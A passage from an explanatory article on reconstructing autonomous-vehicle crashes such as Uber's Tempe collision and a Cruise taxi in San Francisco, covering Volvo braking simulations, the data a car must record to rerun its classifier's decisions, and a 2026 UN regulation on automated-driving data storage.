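Volvo simulated how its own emergency brake, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Varying her movement was good practice because nobody knows her exact path. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking and not whether the camera would have recognised her in the dark. The car was also travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the brake would have come on, just above the 43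 mph maximum for Volvo's pedestrian detection.

An investigator can claim that a specific software version produces a particular output from the recorded input, and that changing one specified factor changes that output in a given fraction of reruns. To claim that the car would have stopped, the investigator must also calculate its motion. To claim that the person would have survived, the investigator needs medical evidence as well.

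### What the car has to record

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. Investigators can use it to check a manufacturer's account. In Tempe, the NTSB compared the speeds in Uber's log with those in Volvo's control modules, which covered 8 to 15 seconds depending on the module, and found them consistent. In San Francisco, Exponent relied on data from Cruise and states that it can't guarantee the data were accurate or complete.

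But such recorders store nothing about a classifier's inputs, and a collision with a pedestrian may not trigger them. One Volvo module registered a sudden deceleration only if the car lost 7 mph within a second. The car in Tempe slowed from 39 mph just before impact to 37 mph 0.7 seconds after it, and the airbags did not deploy.

To rerun and explain a decision, an investigator needs much more:

| Record | Why it matters |
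|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings with exact times, from before the first detection until the car finally stops | In San Francisco, tracking began 38 seconds before impact and the dragging ended 9 seconds after it |
| Scores for all classes, and each object's position, track and predicted path | A log of the winning class alone doesn't show how close the second one was |
| Versions of the software, network weights, settings and map | A wrong label in the map helped to set the taxi moving |
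| Sensor calibration and repairs | The taxi's right front camera was recalibrated on the day of the collision |
| Commands sent to the brakes and steering, and when each took effect | In Tempe, a communication delay left it unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator took over |
| Messages to and from remote staff | They show who could have intervened, and when |

Ten cameras, each recording 2 million pixels at three bytes per pixel and 20 frames a second, produce 1.2 gigabytes of raw images every second, or 72 gigabytes a minute. A car can keep only the last few minutes of images, overwriting older ones, and save them when a trigger occurs. The triggers should include an unexplained contact, a lost pedestrian track and a sudden difference between wheel speeds, as well as a violent deceleration.

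On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on fully automated driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight. The rules cover cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). They don't cover systems that only assist a driver.

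The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China are not party to it and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

Reports differ on when the regulation will enter into force. WAM expected this in roughly a month, while The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party, who expects January 2027. The second date is more credible because it comes from a named official. Manufacturers should work from the final text, numbered 185, because the last round of changes altered the specifications for data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

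Storing "safety-relevant" data does not guarantee that anyone can rerun a classifier. Safety-relevant data such as whether automated driving was active and when the brakes came on helps establish who or what was driving, but it would not have revealed the changing classes in Tempe or the wrong impact location in San Francisco. A manufacturer that wants to explain such decisions should compare the regulation's list with what its own software needs for a rerun, then test the recording before any collision by reproducing an ordinary drive from it.
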